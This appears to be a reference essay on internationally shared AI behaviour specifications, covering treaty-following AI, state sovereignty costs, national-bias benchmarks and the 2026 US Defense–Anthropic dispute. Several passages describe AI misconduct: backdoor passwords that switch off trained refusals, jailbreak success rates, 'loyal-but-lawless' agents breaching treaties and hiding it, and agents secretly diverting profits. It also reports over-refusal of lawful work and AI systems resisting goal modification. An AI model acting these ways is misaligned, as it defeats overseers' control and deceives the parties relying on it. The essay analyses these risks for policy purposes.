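# Shared International Rules for AI Behaviour: Why States Might Refuse Them and How to Make Them Acceptable

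## What a shared AI behaviour specification is

A shared AI behaviour specification is a text in which two or more states agree how their AI systems must behave, and which each state then uses to train those systems. It extends what developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, which is to write a document stating how they intend a model to act and use it in training. Such a document may be called a behaviour specification, a model spec or a constitution. In the international version, governments would negotiate part of the text. The rules that are the same for every party form the common core. Each state may add a national layer of rules for its own systems, but these are valid only where they do not conflict with the core.

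The central rule in the proposals so far is that an AI system should refuse to help its own government break an international agreement. No group of states has publicly adopted such a rule. A government might well resist it, because accepting it would mean having AI systems that sometimes put a treaty ahead of what the government sees as the national interest.

### The documents that companies train on

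OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024 and the latest on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version, which OpenAI organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI's fuller account from March 2026 is therefore probably still a fair guide to how the document works.

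OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts a "chain of command" at the core of the Model Spec, a ranking that determines which instruction the model follows when two conflict. OpenAI gives every rule and instruction an authority level. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company set the levels in September 2025 as root, system, developer, user and guideline, from highest to lowest. The model should refuse a user's request for help making a bomb because a safety rule near the top outranks the request. If a user asks the model to mock them, it should generally go along because the request outranks a low-level default against abuse. The October 2026 revision updated the chain of command, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a familiar division of labour in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers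 direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both.

OpenAI's hard rules, which no customer can override, already include avoiding behaviour that could violate laws, so its models can refuse a paying customer on legal grounds. Under a shared specification, models would refuse a government on the same basis. OpenAI also describes the good of humanity as the company's goal, but does not ask its models to pursue it on their own initiative. It wants them to follow the chain of command even where some people would disagree with the result. States could copy this restraint, so that a model refuses because of a text they signed rather than its own view of what is right.

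Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), dated 21 January 2026, which describes itself as a detailed account of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. It relies more on explained principles than on fixed rules, though it keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). It runs to 84 pages, and its primary audience is Claude (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for people. A shared specification would have to serve both audiences, because officials must be able to sign it and a model must be able to learn from it.

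### How training on a specification shapes a model

A developer can give a model rules in two ways. The simpler is a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before each conversation, which whoever runs the model can delete or rewrite. The other is to train the rules into the model, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes an example of the second method. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and later published the full constitution.

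Training of this kind has at least two steps. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude itself uses the constitution to write many kinds of synthetic training data, including material that helps it learn and understand the constitution. Anthropic also uses the constitution to rank responses. In the usual form of this technique, the model drafts several answers to the same request, a judge (often another AI model) scores them against the document, and training shifts the model's weights towards the kind of answer that scored well. After many rounds, the model tends to behave as the document describes, even when the document is not in its prompt.

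This produces a propensity, which is what the system tends to do rather than what it is able to do. A model that refuses to help build a weapon may still contain the knowledge needed to build one.

### Why training does not guarantee obedience

OpenAI acknowledges that its models depart from the Spec. Training can lag behind a revision because the company usually aims to write the text up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour. Training can also inadvertently teach something that conflicts with the Spec. Two other causes are harder to remove. No training process can cover every situation a model will meet, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then act differently when the situation changes.

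These last two problems are likely to arise with treaty breaches, because breaches are rare and vary in form, and the officials who order them have strong reasons to describe the task as something else.

Revising a specification does not close the gap between its text and how models behave. After the October 2026 revision, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec and said it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Reuters. Askell and colleagues also concede that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". OpenAI measures the gap with test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, and it reports broad improvement over time. However, those results come from a company testing models that it wants to comply, and a government that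 has agreed to a rule under diplomatic pressure may not want its models to comply.

### What binds states

Unlike domestic law, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A government that dislikes a clause can bargain for a different one or stay out, and many treaties let a party withdraw later. Most treaties also have no world authority to enforce them. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but each of its five permanent members can veto such a decision. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if those states have accepted its jurisdiction.

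Agreements therefore survive mostly because the parties find them useful, care about their reputations, or expect others to retaliate if they cheat. These incentives work better when cheating is visible, so arms control depends heavily on verification, meaning processes or tools that give one party grounds for confidence that another is keeping the rules. The first of the two proposals below came out of work on verification.

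### The Scher and Thiergart proposal

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) asks how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Most of the mechanisms it lists concern hardware: counting chips, inspecting data centres, and confirming that nobody is running a prohibited training run. The shared specification is one of many mechanisms on the list, and it responds to a weakness in the others, which is that AI systems that can do research could help a state get around the restrictions.

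For example, one of those restrictions could permit only slow links between small groups of chips. This would hinder the training of large models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous volumes of data, but not the answering of users' questions, which requires very little. Scher and Thiergart estimated the effect for Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model from 2024, assuming groups of 128 chips. Conventional training would need about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction for each group. Newer methods of distributed training exchange data less often and compress it first, and by their rough estimate these could cut the requirement to about 13 megabytes per second, ten thousand times less. As an illustration, they suggested a cap of one megabit per second, about a hundred times lower still. Training would fit under that cap if methods improved by another factor of a hundred,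 and a state with capable AI researchers could assign them to work on this.

The proposed remedy is for the parties to train their AI systems to refuse such work. In general, the model would not help violate international treaties, or, more narrowly, would abide by international agreements about AI development. Two more specific examples in the proposal are "The model will not execute military first-strikes" and "The model will engage in X benefit sharing", where X stands for whatever the parties agree on. A model can satisfy the first by declining an order, but the second requires it to act. If a government never gave its systems the task of sharing anything, they would have nothing to refuse.

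Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of the idea as medium, "but maybe very difficult", and put the time needed at "1–100? years". The low end reflects their view that a serious research effort could make the models of 2024 resistant to jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get a model past its rules) within a few years. The high end reflects the possibility that reliably instilling any specification in a much more advanced system is as hard as the whole alignment problem, which is to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A range this wide is of little use as a forecast and is better read as an admission that nobody could put an upper limit on the time.

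Treaties raise two further difficulties of their own. A ban on making biological weapons never needs to change, but the rules of an AI agreement will, so the rules built into a model must be updatable without becoming easy to tamper with. The more serious difficulty is that the developer may cheat. A state could train in a hidden password that switches the refusals off, or retrain the finished model to remove them. Scher and Thiergart observed that researchers working on preventing such retraining mostly assume an attacker with less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training. A government might use more than 100% if it could do so in secret. They still thought the measure worth pursuing, because it adds nothing to the cost of running a model and probably little to the cost of training one.

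They wrote only one sentence about the politics, warning that countries might not agree because of the side effects, or the fear of them, "from a model not prioritizing national interests". They did not say which interests or countries they meant, and they cited no case of a government refusing anything on these grounds. The warning is a plausible conjecture by two specialists in verification, and it needs testing against what states have done.

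### Treaty-following AI

The idea that an AI system might refuse its principal (the person or body whose instructions it acts on, here usually a government) on legal grounds is older than either proposal. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar, had proposed law-following AI, agents designed to obey the people they serve except where obeying would break the law. Scher and Thiergart suggested that training a model to respect international agreements might be about as feasible as training it to follow applicable laws.

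In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi extend O'Keefe's idea to the international level. They define treaty-following AI agents as those that generally follow their principals' instructions loyally but refuse to take actions that would violate a designated treaty. An AI-guiding treaty is the treaty text those agents consult, together with the institutions around it. The agent checks its instructions against that text and carries them out if it finds no breach.

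Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal differs from Scher and Thiergart's mostly in purpose. Scher and Thiergart wanted to stop AI from undermining an agreement about AI, and the specification was one of dozens of verification tools. Maas and Olasunkanmi offer a commitment device, which a state adopts now so that it cannot easily go back on its word later. If AI agents come to carry out a large share of a state's business, a state whose agents will not breach a treaty has made a promise that is hard to break quietly. Maas and Olasunkanmi concentrate on treaties written specifically for AI, but they think the method could extend to the laws of war, export controls, human rights and mutual defence commitments. They cite one modest commercial precedent, Scale AI's marketing of a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the norms of international humanitarian law.

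In principle, treaty-following AI also adapts somewhat better to rule changes. If the agent has learned to consult the treaty text in force, the parties can amend that text without training a new rule into every model.

Maas and Olasunkanmi say the mechanism would be "verifiable and self-executing" if it proves technically and legally feasible. That condition matters because a state's promise about its agents reassures others only if they can confirm that the agents are treaty-following. Hidden passwords and secret retraining threaten this design as much as the other. The proposal also sets aside agents that private companies deploy, which leaves open whether a government could pass a forbidden task to a contractor.

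### Two states and one clause

An invented case helps to keep these questions concrete. Two states are negotiating an agreement on AI. One, called Leader here, has the most capable models and the most chips. The other, Follower, has good models of its own but is some way behind. They have provisionally agreed that neither will train a model above a certain size without the other's approval, and that both will accept slow links between groups of chips in their large data centres. One clause remains open: *the AI systems of each party will not help to violate this agreement.*

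Suppose Leader and Follower both sign, and both successfully train their AI systems to follow the clause. An official in Follower's science ministry asks the ministry's system for a way to train an oversized model across the slow links without the inspectors noticing. The system refuses. The official can still give the problem to human engineers, because the clause only stops AI systems from helping. In Leader, a hospital engineer asks for a better way to compress medical images so that they travel faster over a poor connection. The agreement doesn't forbid this, so the system should help. A request from a university laboratory in either country for a method of training small models over slow connections falls between these two cases. The work is lawful, but the method might later be used to train a large model.

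## Working out what a state stands to lose and gain

Leader and Follower might both refuse the clause on their AI systems in the name of the national interest, but mean different things by it. Follower may fear that a ministry's system will refuse an order in an emergency. Leader may think that the clause restricts its own powerful systems in exchange for restrictions on weaker ones. A change to the text that satisfies one may not address the other's concern, so a drafter has to know which loss a government has in mind.

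Scholars of international relations call such losses sovereignty costs. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), describe these as low when a state promises only to act differently on one issue, higher when it gives an outside body authority over its decisions, and highest when an agreement reaches into its relations with its own citizens or territory. Under an ordinary treaty, a government can still break its promise and accept the consequences. A shared specification partly removes that option, because the government's own AI systems would refuse to carry out the breach. The state therefore gives up more sovereignty than it would under an ordinary treaty with the same wording.

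### Six objections

The easiest objection to picture is that a government's AI systems might refuse an urgent order in a crisis. The government loses an option it would have chosen if the order breaches the treaty, while refusing a lawful order is a false refusal. Scher and Thiergart's example of a rule against military first strikes could produce either outcome. A government that believes an attack is hours away may regard a strike as self-defence, and a system in a command centre might have little information about the situation beyond what officials told it.

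Models are already cautious about work of this kind, without any treaty rules. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. When the user wanted to gain power at another party's expense, the models refused 13.8% of the time if the other party was an individual and 41.3% if it was a whole society. The odds of refusal were 2.7 times as high for requests about government as for the average setting.

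A separate complaint is that a leader and a follower would lose unequal amounts. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the classic account of this problem, argues that a state with no higher authority to protect it has to worry about how much its partners gain, because a partner may later become an enemy. If a state gains V from a deal and its partner gains W, Grieco puts the deal's value to the state at V − k(W − V), where k measures how much the state minds the gap. The value of k is small between close allies and large between rivals. A state can therefore turn down a deal that would make it better off if its partner would gain much more.

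The same rules can take more from one state than from another, since a ban on some use of AI matters more to the state whose systems are better at it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the US government. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found, for example, that the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by April 2026 was about eight months behind the best US models. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out in *Treaty-Following AI* that a state behind in AI may also doubt any promise to share the benefits, because the leader could withdraw the promise as the gap grew.

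A government may also fear that foreigners will decide what the rules mean. Its rivals could do this through votes on a court or committee or, less obviously, by influencing the text on which developers train their models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, measured how far models agreed with pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian framings in different languages, and suggested that information warfare may shape training text and so spread geopolitical bias. If so, a state could shift a model's understanding of a word such as "aggression" without proposing an amendment to the rules.

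A state may fear that an AI system has a hidden bias and will apply neutral rules more strictly to one state than to another. This could happen without anyone intending it. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A government that cannot rule out such differences in its own systems, or in a rival's, may prefer not to let AI systems block its orders.

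Losing the power to change policy affects future governments most. A new administration can usually leave a treaty by giving notice, but it would still inherit AI systems that its predecessor had trained to follow that treaty. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) considered whether the United States could reassure its rivals by writing respect for other states' sovereignty into its model specifications. For such a guarantee to last, each generation of AI would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked it. Patell and Guest warned that this would suppress the ability to modify an AI system's goals, which many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents, and that the same technique could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. Making a rule harder to remove therefore reassures other states more, but it also increases the risks and the loss of control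 for the state that accepts it.

Some shared rules would conflict with domestic values or law. A negotiator might, for example, propose an honesty rule like OpenAI's for the common core. But *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) explains that companies in China have to follow content safety regulations, some of which cover political topics. A rule requiring truthful answers about recent Chinese history could force a Chinese developer to break either the rule or the regulations. A US government would object just as strongly to a rule that made American systems respect foreign censorship. Abbott and Snidal's account implies that states lose the most from such rules, because they govern what a state's own citizens may read and say. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that the problem is growing because states' values are diverging and states no longer agree on basic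 facts.

### A test for joining

A simple calculation shows how these losses combine. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. A state should join if:

q·b + a > p·c + v

| Term | Meaning | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | Gain if rivals keep the rules | 100 | 40 |
| q | Confidence that they do, from 0 to 1 | to find | to find |
| a | Side benefits, such as access to technology | 5 | 5 |
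| p | Chance that a rule blocks something the state values | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| c | Cost when that happens | 300 | 300 |
| v | Exposure from inspection | 10 | 10 |

Each state stands to lose 0.1 × 300 + 10 = 40. Side benefits offset 5 of that, so the expected gain from restraining the rival must exceed 35. For Follower, this means that q, its confidence that Leader will keep the rules, must be above 0.35. If q is only 0.3, Follower's expected benefits total 35, less than the 40 it stands to lose, and it refuses. Leader gains less from restraining a weaker rival, so its confidence in Follower must be above 0.875.

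The objections affect the calculation in different ways. In a crisis refusal, a frozen policy or a clash with domestic values, a rule blocks something the government wants, so these objections determine p and c. Foreign influence and hidden tilt raise p, possibly without the government knowing. This matters more to Leader, which should refuse if p rises above about 0.117, even if it is certain that Follower will comply, while Follower can tolerate a p of up to about 0.32.

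Analysing unequal loss also requires Grieco's formula. When q is 1, Leader gains 5 in absolute terms and Follower gains 65. The gap is 60, so the deal is worth 5 − 60k to Leader. That value is negative for any k above about 0.083, so Leader would stay out if it minded Follower's advantage even slightly.

Chatham House's analysis of the main powers fits these terms fairly well. It argues that the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has no incentive to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home, which suggests a low b. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, which suggests a high v. Many developing countries depend on technology from the United States or China and prioritise access to it, so the deciding term for them may be a.

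Patell and Guest give a reason to think a leader's side benefits could be larger than the 5 in the table. Rivals who feared that a US lead in AI threatened their survival might attack before the lead became decisive. Restraint that rivals found credible would make such a war less likely, and the United States would also benefit from that. If this raised Leader's a from 5 to 20, the confidence it needed would fall from 0.875 to 0.5.

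One weakness of the test is that it can treat a small chance of disaster as equal to a large chance of inconvenience. For example, a 10% chance of losing 300 counts the same as a certain loss of 30. Few governments think about national survival this way, and a government that considers some losses unacceptable at any probability will refuse the rules whatever the other numbers are.

### Whether models favour particular countries

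Researchers have tested many AI models for national tilt, mostly models that give advice or opinions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was one of the first large benchmarks. It put different countries into the same 400 expert-written scenarios and asked seven models from 2024 a total of 66,473 questions. When the choice was whether or not to use force, three of the models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B) advised the United States and the United Kingdom to use it more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia.

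This shows that a country's name changes the advice, though it is hard to say whom the change favours. A hawkish official in Washington might welcome a model that recommends force, while a cautious one would see it as pushing the country into wars. Jensen and colleagues used some scenarios that suited only certain countries, but the pattern mostly held when they kept only those common to all five. *Hawkish AI?*, a later paper by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, tested DeepSeek on similar scenarios and found it about as inclined to escalate as Gemini, Qwen2 and the small Llama model, and significantly more so than GPT-4o.

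CAISI, a US government body, compared three DeepSeek models with four US models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The underlying rates were low. For one dataset, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2 to 3% for the US models. CAISI later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with an expanded set of questions, so its scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* puts the model's agreement with party talking points at about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. A shared specification would have to work in several languages, and inspectors who tested in only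 one could miss this kind of bias.

CAISI works for one of the two rivals, and its test looked only for Chinese official narratives, so it could not have detected a bias towards Washington. Ozerov's results, published by the testing company Vals AI, are less uniform. Ozerov put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models, and some Chinese models openly criticised their government. One of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Ozerov's measure also has a national standpoint, since it counts an answer as pro-China if the answer portrays the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective.

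CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek may matter more for q than for tilt. When testers applied a common jailbreaking technique to plainly malicious requests, DeepSeek's most secure model went along with 94% of them, while the US models did so for 8%. If Follower's systems were that easy to jailbreak, Leader would have little reason to rely on them, even if Follower had signed sincerely.

#### Whether the tilt follows the maker

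A model can side against the country that built it, contrary to what a government might assume. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, had models vote on 5,555 divisive resolutions that the UN General Assembly had adopted between 1946 and 2025. The United States had opposed 2,104 of them while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported them. OpenAI's GPT-5, an American model, backed 96.1% of these, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, backed only 36.1%.

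The difference between the two models in those figures probably reflects how often each supports resolutions in general more than a preference for any state. GPT-5 supported 97.3% of all the resolutions and DeepSeek 37.8%, and each voted on the contested ones much as it did on the rest. This would explain why the American model appears to side with China and the Chinese model with the United States. Even so, a government cannot infer a model's positions from where its developer is based.

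Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, tested four models against 722 records from the UN Security Council. In one of five tests, they asked the models which of two permanent members was more uncooperative or irresponsible, and compared the answers with a ranking based on the members' votes. All four models, including the Chinese-made Qwen3, rated China worse than its votes implied on six of the Council's eight functions, and the United Kingdom better than its votes implied on six or seven. The vote-based ranking penalises a vote against a draft resolution whatever the draft contained, so a critic could argue that the models were drawing on relevant facts that voting records omit.

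In another test, Choi and colleagues took resolutions that had passed, told the models that one permanent member had vetoed them, and asked which. Three of the models named Russia most often, while GPT-4o-mini, made by OpenAI, most often named the United States. The models had only each country's reputation to go on. A treaty-following system might have to make a similar guess about who broke a rule when the facts are unclear. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) describes a related effect, in which four models rated the same policy differently depending on which states endorsed it.

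The strongest evidence that developers influence the tilt comes from a comparison of models before and after their final stages of training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven small models from seven companies in the United States, France and China, comparing each base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the finished chat model. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. They also asked each question with the countries in reverse order, to cancel out any preference for the one named first.

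Most of the base models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 base model scored −0.15 on a scale where zero means no preference between China and its opponent. The chat model scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven families, the later training moved the model in the direction expected from the developer's home country or region. With only seven families, a split this uneven could occur by chance about one time in eight. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up strongly pro-China, while the other three finished near neutral or below it.

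This matters for a shared specification because developers apply their specifications in those later stages of training. Two states could agree on every word of a common core and still produce systems with opposite tilts, since each would do its own training. A state that trains its own system can at least look for a tilt and correct it, while one that relies on a foreign model has less control.

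#### How large the tilt is in refusals

PowerBench, by Martorell and colleagues, comes closest to the behaviour that a shared specification would govern because it measured refusals. It gave 12 American and 12 Chinese models the same requests with the nationalities swapped, so that a user on the US side sought to reduce the power of someone on the China side, and then the roles were reversed. The models tilted against the United States. When the user wanted the other party to lose power but would gain none, the odds of refusal were 17% lower if the target was on the US side. But the models were more willing to help the United States gain power when nobody else lost any. The direction of the tilt did not depend on the developer's country, and there was no detectable tilt in requests that shifted no power.

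The difference in refusal rates between the two sides was small in absolute terms, at most 1.7 percentage points for any type of request. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so a system that works through a treaty before answering might behave differently. A tilt of this size would not trouble most states. In the invented example, adding 1.7 points to p would raise the confidence that Follower needs from 0.35 to about 0.40. For Leader, it would raise p from 0.1 to 0.117, just high enough that no amount of confidence would be sufficient. A leader already close to refusing could therefore cite even a slight tilt as a serious reason to refuse.

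### The reply that a lawless AI is also a liability

All six objections compare a treaty-following system with one that simply does what its government wants. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that the second kind, which they call "loyal-but-lawless", would harm its government too. Such an agent might breach a treaty without an order because it judged that the breach would help its government. Other states could not easily tell this from a breach the government had ordered, and would tend to assume it was one. A government that meant to keep its word would then struggle to prove it, and other states would trust its future promises less. Injured states might also impose sanctions or suspend their own obligations.

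Human officials can also breach treaties without orders, but Maas and Olasunkanmi expect AI agents to do so more often. Many people would balk at an illegal order, leak it to the press, or worry about prosecution and their careers. An AI agent has no such fears and may be better at hiding what it did. Maas and Olasunkanmi also cite experiments in which people behaved less honestly when delegating a task to a machine, and machine agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

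O'Keefe made a related argument about agreements that parties sign before advanced AI exists and must carry out afterwards. Suppose two companies agree to adopt common safety measures and split the profits from advanced AI. One company's agent, told to maximize the value of the company's shares, could secretly earn money elsewhere and send it straight to the shareholders, bypassing the company and leaving the partner no practical way to claim its half. The partner would foresee this and refuse to sign. The same reasoning applies if Leader promises Follower a share of future benefits, and both would lose a deal they wanted because neither could vouch for its agents.

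O'Keefe's remedy was for both parties to use only agents that follow the law, instruct them to treat the agreement as binding, and let a neutral inspector check them under a duty of confidentiality. Any ambiguity in the agreement would be resolved in favour of constraining the agents more. This rule would reassure the other side, but it would also increase false refusals and so raise p, which makes governments reluctant to join.

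With this reply, the test for joining also counts a loss from staying out. If Leader's confidence is 0.8, the two sides of the test come to 37 and 40, so Leader refuses. If lawless agents would make it lose more than 3 in credit elsewhere, it should join instead. A state that depends on many treaties could easily lose that much.

The reply is weaker for a state that expects to gain from breaking the rules. Patell and Guest give two reasons why reputation may not restrain such a state. First, a state whose AI gave it overwhelming superiority might no longer care how others responded to a broken promise, so an aggressive state could act with restraint until it had that advantage and then break its word. Second, a government that sincerely promises restraint today may have different leaders or ambitions by the time it could dominate. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish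 a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited.

This limits the reply more than it refutes it. A state has to be fairly sure of lasting dominance before it can disregard its reputation, and an eight-month lead does not guarantee that. Most states will never be in that position, and will more often be tempted by a single valuable breach, such as Follower secretly training an oversized model. If the breach is worth 30 to Follower and exposure would lose it 100 in credit, Follower can expect to gain by cheating whenever the chance of exposure is below 30%. Agents that are good at hiding their actions lower that chance, so this skill makes lawless agents attractive to a government planning to cheat, as well as worrying to other states.

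A government could accept the reply and still reject a shared specification. It could train its agents to breach a treaty only on a written order from a senior official, which would prevent unauthorised breaches while leaving the government free to order one. Other states would still be unable to tell an authorised breach from an accident unless they could inspect the agents and the orders. A government that wants other states to trust it would have to decide whether keeping that freedom is worth allowing the inspections.

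## What governments have refused and accepted so far

Nobody has publicly asked a government to accept a clause like the one Leader and Follower are considering. The nearest evidence comes from governments that turned down something similar, such as a supplier's conditions on the use of its AI, an international body with a say over the technology, or a binding rule on weapons. A government could reject all of these and still agree to a rule that its rivals had to follow too, so its reasons for refusing matter more than the refusal itself.

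The US government's quarrel with Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it ended in court and the litigation made internal emails and memoranda public.

### The "any lawful use" policy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the US Department of Defense, set its terms for AI suppliers in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A supplier's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its model.

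Hegseth's main argument was speed. The memorandum describes military AI as a race in which the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and let a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" waive any requirement not set by statute. Inspectors checking each new model against the common core of a shared specification would have to finish within those 30 days or delay its military use. If the United States adopted the core by executive policy rather than statute, the board might be able to waive it.

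The memorandum also contains a version of the objection about hidden bias. Hegseth banned models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and ordered objectivity benchmarks within 90 days. These measures were aimed at American developers, so a government can suspect bias in AI built at home as well as in a rival's.

### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic supplied a version called Claude Gov under a looser usage policy than its commercial one. The policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At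 first, the Department did not treat those limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant for the Department's three million staff. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two.

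Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each of the company's limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do, though a better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, Anthropic thought lawmakers had not written the law with AI's abilities in mind, a problem that better models would make worse.

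Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

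### The government's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The serious constitutional argument behind this rhetoric is that the elected president commands the armed forces, and nobody elected the executives of an AI company. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) made a more practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, saying that a military cannot plan with confidence if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses of it.

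Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote the four-page memorandum behind the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Two episodes had added to the distrust. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked the executive's questions to the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Michael wrote that the questions raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable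 its software.

If Michael's account of the telephone call is right, Anthropic was offering flexibility, but the Department understood the offer as a demand that Anthropic approve its operations. A crisis exception that requires an outsider to answer the phone is of little use to a commander with minutes to decide, and it would be even less useful if the outsider were a committee that included the enemy's representative.

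### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing what Michael feared. Its usage policy was a contractual promise that it could not enforce technically. It could not see the Department's prompts. The monitoring built into Claude Gov could not intervene, and it recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read. A deployed model does not change on its own. To alter it, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, and the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had asked about.

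The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin concluded that the government's only remaining reason was distrust of the company, and that its real purpose was to punish a critic. The evidence included the threat to use the Defense Production Act, since a government would be unlikely to force a company it suspected of sabotage to supply its armed forces. Michael had also written to Amodei about the draft contract on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here".

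The record contains one plain example of Claude refusing government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Questions about dangerous diseases are routine there, but a model trained for the public may treat them as suspicious. Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement to suit the agency's work, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Drafters could address false refusals like these in the same way by letting the national layer identify which agencies do such work, provided that other states could check the list.

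### Two courts

Hegseth had invoked two laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Includes manipulating a product so as to deny its function |
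| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

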